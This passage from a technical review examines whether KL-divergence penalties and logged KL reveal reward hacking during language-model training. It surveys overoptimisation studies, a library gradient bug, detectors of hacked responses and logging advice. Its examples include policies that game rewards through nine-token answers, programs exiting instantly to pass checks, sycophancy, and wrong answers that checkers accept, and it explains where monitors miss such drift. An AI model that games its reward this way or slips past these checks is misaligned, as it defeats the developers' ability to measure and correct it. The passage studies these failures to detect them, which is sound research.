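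Language models are not ideal imitators, and the chat experiment tested only part of the argument, but it does suggest that an imitator can assign too much probability to simple behaviour. If a policy with a KL of at most 10 nats stays silent almost all the time, the reference model must assign that behaviour a probability of at least roughly one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher repeatedly says nothing in that large a share of real conversations. They propose a reference that gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the humans, and asks for help when those models disagree. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this reference would also hold relative to the humans themselves, but nobody yet knows how to build such a reference at a practical scale.

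The quality of the reference policy matters even when a program checks the answers. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem correctly 6% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 2% of the time. Both kinds of answer earn the same reward, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong. As the penalty coefficient β approaches zero, these wrong answers rise from 2% of all responses to 25%.

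Ordinary training can do better or worse than this optimum. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The checker accepted the right answer and some planted wrong ones. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted probability, averaged over the problems.

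When each planted answer was acceptable on only one problem, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 13% to about 2.5%. The problems share parameters, so each time the model gave a planted answer on a problem where it was not accepted, the update made that answer less likely on every problem. With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, the share stayed at 13%, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. Most of this loss came from keeping the reference policy's mix of accepted answers, because with 13% of them wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded about 87%.

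When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, no problem lowered its share. At three times the learning rate of the main comparison, training raised the share of wrong answers by an average of 60 percentage points. Keeping the reference policy's mix of accepted answers would have been better in that case. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Their model had only about 100,000 parameters, and they have not tested which case is more common in large language models.

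## Drift and reward hacking that the reported divergence did not reveal

A model can get worse during training while its proxy reward rises and its logged KL looks normal. There are three possible explanations:

1. The limit did not act. The software computed the surrogate wrongly, let it pass its threshold, or applied a gradient that did not reduce it.
2. The log tracked the wrong quantity. Its values were correct, but they compared the wrong policies, ran in the wrong direction or came from the wrong contexts.
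3. The harm fell within the limit. The developers knew the intended divergence and accepted it, and quality fell anyway.

Anyone with the trained model, the starting model and a trusted measure of quality can find out why the reported divergence did not reveal a problem. They should first recompute the logged quantity with separate code and check that the penalty's gradient reduces it. If either check fails, the limit was not in effect. If both succeed, they should sample fresh responses from the trained policy and estimate the sequence-level reverse KL to the starting model. A value far above the logged one means that the wrong quantity was logged. If the value is within the limit and quality has still fallen, the limit allowed the change that caused the harm.

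Among the earlier cases, the limit did not constrain the policy when k1 was in the loss, and neither did the upper clipping limit in the image-generation runs that GRPO-Guard examined. When training repeatedly resets the reference policy, the log tracks the wrong quantity, because each logged KL is small while the total divergence grows. The chat policy that sent empty messages did its harm while staying within an exact KL budget.

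### Gold scores at a known divergence

The best-known experiment on reward hacking, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured the divergence directly. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

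The proxy score kept rising with KL, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √KL from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- PPO: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. The KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000.

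Under these formulas, best-of-n loses all its gold-score improvement at four times the KL where the gold score peaks, and PPO loses it at about 7.4 times. PPO's peak is also very sensitive to the proxy. If a/b is 3, the gold score peaks at 55 nats, but if b is 20% larger with a unchanged, it peaks at 20 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so a KL that is safe with one reward model can be far past the peak with another.

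Most runs had no KL penalty, so they had no limit on divergence that could have failed. The KL was known, but neither it nor the proxy score indicated the point where quality began to fall.

Gao and colleagues also tested KL penalties, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on the KL reached, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. This may be because the optimum under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward available at its KL, but not necessarily the highest gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

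This finding also supports monitoring KL. If the gold score depends only on KL in a given setup, a developer can locate the peak once with gold evaluations and stop later runs there. But this stopping point does not transfer between methods, since PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, while PPO has no such limit. Without a penalty, PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, matching the earlier calculation for repeated updates in one direction.

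#### Direct preference methods

Training directly on preference pairs uses no separate proxy reward, but it produces the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. SLiC stops widening a pair's log-ratio gap once the gap is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the win rate stood in for gold reward.

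Win rates rose with KL and then fell. Runs that allowed more KL often peaked after only a quarter of the data and got worse as KL continued to grow. The smallest model reached much higher KL values and declined almost immediately. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same β, and the largest model trained with it hardly declined. The PPO formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for that formula.

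Other common training statistics were less informative than KL. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the weak relation came entirely from differences in model size. Training loss predicted the win rate no better. A developer who logged only loss and accuracy could have missed the decline in win rate, but Rafailov and colleagues also measured the KL, so they knew the values at which the decline occurred.

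A falling log-probability for preferred responses was not a reliable warning either. Rafailov and colleagues used this fall to approximate forward KL, because the reference policy had been fine-tuned on similar responses. As the log-probability fell, win rates first improved and then declined.

#### More preference data

How much KL a proxy can support also depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gold reward can rise by at most

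σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, that happens at 13.3 nats if p is 1 and at 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Doubling the data extends the useful budget by at most 0.69 nats.

The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form of the relationship remains uncertain.

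This work extends the earlier results to larger models and more data, but does not repeat the test of KL penalties. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference policy, without training a policy. Their theory explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In their proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data, so optimising it harder never lowers the average gold reward. But a real proxy can be wrong in a consistent direction, especially on unusual responses.

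### A correction with the wrong gradient

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in the TRL training library's token weights, π/μ, which correct the KL penalty for samples from an older policy. (Bajaj's formula divides by the reference policy's probability, but the standard correction divides by the behaviour policy's.) With one setting, TRL gave every token in a response the average ratio for that response. Bajaj reports that loss and reward looked normal, and that a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification.

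If the code weights every token's KL estimate by the response's average probability ratio instead of the token's own ratio, the logged KL can be exactly right while the gradient is wrong. On the first step after sampling, every ratio and their average equal 1, apart from numerical error. But differentiating the weight should multiply each token's KL estimate by the gradient of that token's own log-probability. If one token in a 100-token response has an estimate of 5 nats and the others have zero, the correct term penalises only that token, with a weight of 5. With the shared ratio, it penalises all 100 tokens with a weight of 0.05 each. Recomputing the KL would not reveal this bug, but comparing the gradient with an exact one on a tiny model would.

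The case study does not report divergence for any affected run, so the effect on drift is unknown. Bajaj also writes that KL typically stays within its configured bound during reward hacking, but gives no measurement of this. Gao and colleagues, whose results Bajaj cites, used no KL penalty in most runs, and KL rose throughout training.

### Correct values of the wrong quantity

Some training methods for image generators measure the policy's distance from a reference that follows the policy. Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) that a fixed reference becomes a poor match for the training images as the policy changes. But if the reference follows too quickly, the policy can drift steadily, as it can under repeated resets, and exploit flaws in the reward.

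Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty towards the fixed pretrained model. When they compute the penalty, the pretrained model uses classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, while the policy trains without it. The two therefore differ before training begins, and the penalty can fall because the policy learns to imitate guidance. The penalty helps anchor the policy, but its value does not measure drift from the starting model.

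#### Which direction detects a new behaviour?

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test which direction of KL better reveals a new behaviour during otherwise harmless drift. The starting policy is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmless drift shifts the mean by δ. Hacking moves 5% of the probability to a new peak centred at 6. The table gives KL estimates from 2,048 samples, without and with the new peak.

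| Harmless drift δ | Forward KL: without, with | Reverse KL: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043, 0.094 | 0.043, 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 0.120, 0.171 | 0.120, 0.819 |
| 1.0 | 0.477, 0.528 | 0.477, 1.161 |
| 2.0 | 2.000, 2.051 | 2.000, 2.624 |

The new peak adds only about 0.05 nats to forward KL, no matter how far away it is. It adds more than 0.6 nats to reverse KL, and would add more if it were further away. Li, Woo and colleagues counted a hack as detected if it raised the KL by at least five standard errors. Forward KL detected the hack in 22% of a grid of drifts and hack sizes, and reverse KL detected it in 63%.

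These percentages depend on the grid and the sample size. Four times as many samples would roughly double each increase when measured in standard errors. The test also assumes that someone knows what the KL would have been without hacking. In the first row, reverse KL with the new peak is 0.745, but a harmless drift of 1.22 would give the same value.

The difference between reverse and forward KL is more useful because a shift in the mean does not affect it, while the new peak adds about 0.6 nats. But it also responds to changes in variety. With no new peak, the difference is 0.49 nats if the policy's standard deviation doubles and −0.49 if it halves. The negative value could offset much of the signal from a real hack.

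Li, Woo and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models for 300 steps on one reward at a time. One reward was for correct answers. The others, which were exploitable, were for short answers, negative answers, or programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. The table gives KL per token from the starting model, first for the exploitable reward and then for correctness.

| Exploitable reward and model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
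|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 1.7B | 3.47, 0.29 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| Short answers, 4B | 4.18, 1.01 | 0.15, 0.68 |
| Negative answers, 1.7B | 4.25, 0.18 | 0.36, 0.13 |
| Negative answers, 4B | 1.46, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.42 |
| Immediate exit, 1.7B | 1.11, 0.069 | 0.50, 0.097 |
| Immediate exit, 4B | 0.82, 0.040 | 0.50, 0.038 |

Reverse KL per token was higher for the exploitable reward in every comparison. Forward KL did not separate the two rewards for short answers on the smaller model, and on the larger model it was lower for the exploitable reward.

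The result depends on dividing KL by response length. Li, Woo and colleagues note that a model trained for brevity may write nine tokens, while one trained for correctness writes hundreds. On the smaller model, nine tokens at 3.47 nats each total about 31 nats, while 300 tokens at 0.29 nats each total 87. A limit of 50 nats per response would allow the useless short answers and block the model that learned to solve problems. Per-token KL, total KL and response length are all needed, because per-token KL can miss drift in long responses, as an earlier example showed, and total KL can miss it in short ones.

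In the main experiments, training the smaller model on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards made it write nine-token answers. It solved 13.8% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 48.1% after training on correctness alone. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and with β = 1 the model learned almost nothing. At β = 0.01, a drift of 31 nats would reduce the reward by 0.31 if the penalty applied to the whole response, which is less than the 0.5 reward for a short answer. The penalty may therefore have worked as designed but been too weak. Identifying the cause of the collapse would require both the KL of the penalised runs and a check of the penalty's gradient.

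### Do cheap changes of style barely move KL?

Reverse KL detects hacks that are rare under the starting model but is much less sensitive to common ones. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a screen, argues that KL need not rise in proportion to reward when the original model already gives a high-reward response a high probability. It therefore multiplies the KL penalty by the reward divided by the maximum reward, so high-reward responses get a stronger penalty whether they are good or bad.

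Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, may be such a common behaviour. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes sycophancy and verbosity as exploits of surface features that are easier to produce than better reasoning. This argument concerns how easily training produces these behaviours, and it does not establish how far they move KL.

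A change in behavior can add little to the measured divergence. If a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time and training raises this to 60%, the reverse KL on those prompts can be as little as 0.19 nats. If such prompts make up a tenth of the total, the change adds as little as 0.019 nats to the average. Some changes of style require a much larger divergence. For example, always opening with a phrase that the reference policy uses 1% of the time requires at least 4.6 nats.

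Rafailov and colleagues provide some direct evidence on length. They measured how well a response's length predicted its log ratio between the trained and reference policies, and found that it did so better in weaker models and under tighter KL budgets. A tight limit therefore did not stop models from relying on length, and may have encouraged them to use such simple features. This test does not measure the resulting loss of quality. A comparable test for sycophancy would be to train policies with and without a reward for agreement and compare their KL at equal levels of general helpfulness.

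### Looking for outliers in the reward model

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for hacking in a reward model's internal representation of each response. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a representation that should retain information about human preferences and little else. They fit a normal distribution to the representations of the supervised model's responses, then calculate each new response's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean, scaled by the spread in each direction and adjusted for correlations.

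If the representations are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so the detector can flag responses farther from the mean than, say, 99% of the supervised model's responses would be. The share of responses flagged is called the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). Miao and colleagues report that, across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were consistently outliers, while normal responses stayed close to the supervised model's.

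Any change the detector finds is also present in the full distribution over responses. Whether it flags a response depends only on the prompt and the response, so by the data-processing inequality the KL between the two policies' flag distributions cannot exceed the KL between the policies. The detector is useful because it can ignore harmless changes. Suppose hacked responses rise from 0.1% to 10% of the total, and the detector flags all of them plus 1% of normal responses. MOP then rises from 1.1% to 10.9%. The same change may add as little as 0.37 nats to the KL between the policies, which would be hard to notice among tens of nats from harmless rewording.

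Outliers among hacked responses do not by themselves show that MOP detects what KL misses. A direct test would compare policies with equal reverse KL but different gold scores and check whether MOP ranks them correctly. PPO and best-of-n policies would suit this test, since Gao and colleagues found that their gold scores can differ at the same KL.

MOP can also miss hacks. If the supervised model already produces a hack often, that hack will not be an outlier, and the compression may discard the information needed to detect others. Labels from GPT-4 cover only the hacks that GPT-4 can identify. Miao and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training. This optimises the policy to keep MOP low, so MOP is no longer an independent check in those runs.

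### Failures after deployment

Bajaj also collected 50 failures of AI systems in use, 36 from public records and 14 composites based on anonymised company cases. By Bajaj's classification, 53% of the public cases were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review. Bajaj discusses one failure in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively, although the airline had no such policy.

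A record of a chatbot's false answer is not enough to show that a divergence constraint was at fault. The answer might have come from reward training, but the starting model might also have given it, or the company might have supplied the wrong documents. Attributing the answer to any of these causes requires the deployed model's divergence from its reference policy, the limit that the developer intended, and quality scores from before and after training.

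### What to log

The table lists what four common measurements can and cannot reveal.

| Logged quantity | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled reverse KL to the fixed starting model | Total drift on typical prompts | Rare prompts and responses, and whether a change is harmful |
| KL for each prompt, and the largest value | Large changes concentrated on a few prompts | Prompts outside the sample, and hacks that need little KL |
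| Clip fraction, the share of tokens whose gradient the clip removes | Whether clipping is active | Drift over many updates, and movement after clipping |
| Held-out gold score | Harm of the kind it measures, at any KL | Other kinds of harm, and the cause |

Developers should estimate KL from fresh responses sampled from the current policy. They can then compare it with the KL at which gold scores peaked in an earlier run, if that run used the same method and reward model.

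The choice of prompts matters most for per-prompt KL, because a random batch usually misses a change confined to rare prompts. With only one or two responses per prompt, the largest estimate may be mostly noise, so the developer should sample more responses for the prompts with the highest estimates.

A policy can drift very far even when the clip fraction is zero, because small updates add up. A high clip fraction is also hard to interpret, since rare tokens and the training-inference mismatch can both raise it.

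Gold scores need enough samples and some protection from being optimised themselves. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, it takes about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, assuming the judge recognises it. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints, its gold score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on prompts that were not used to choose it removes this bias.
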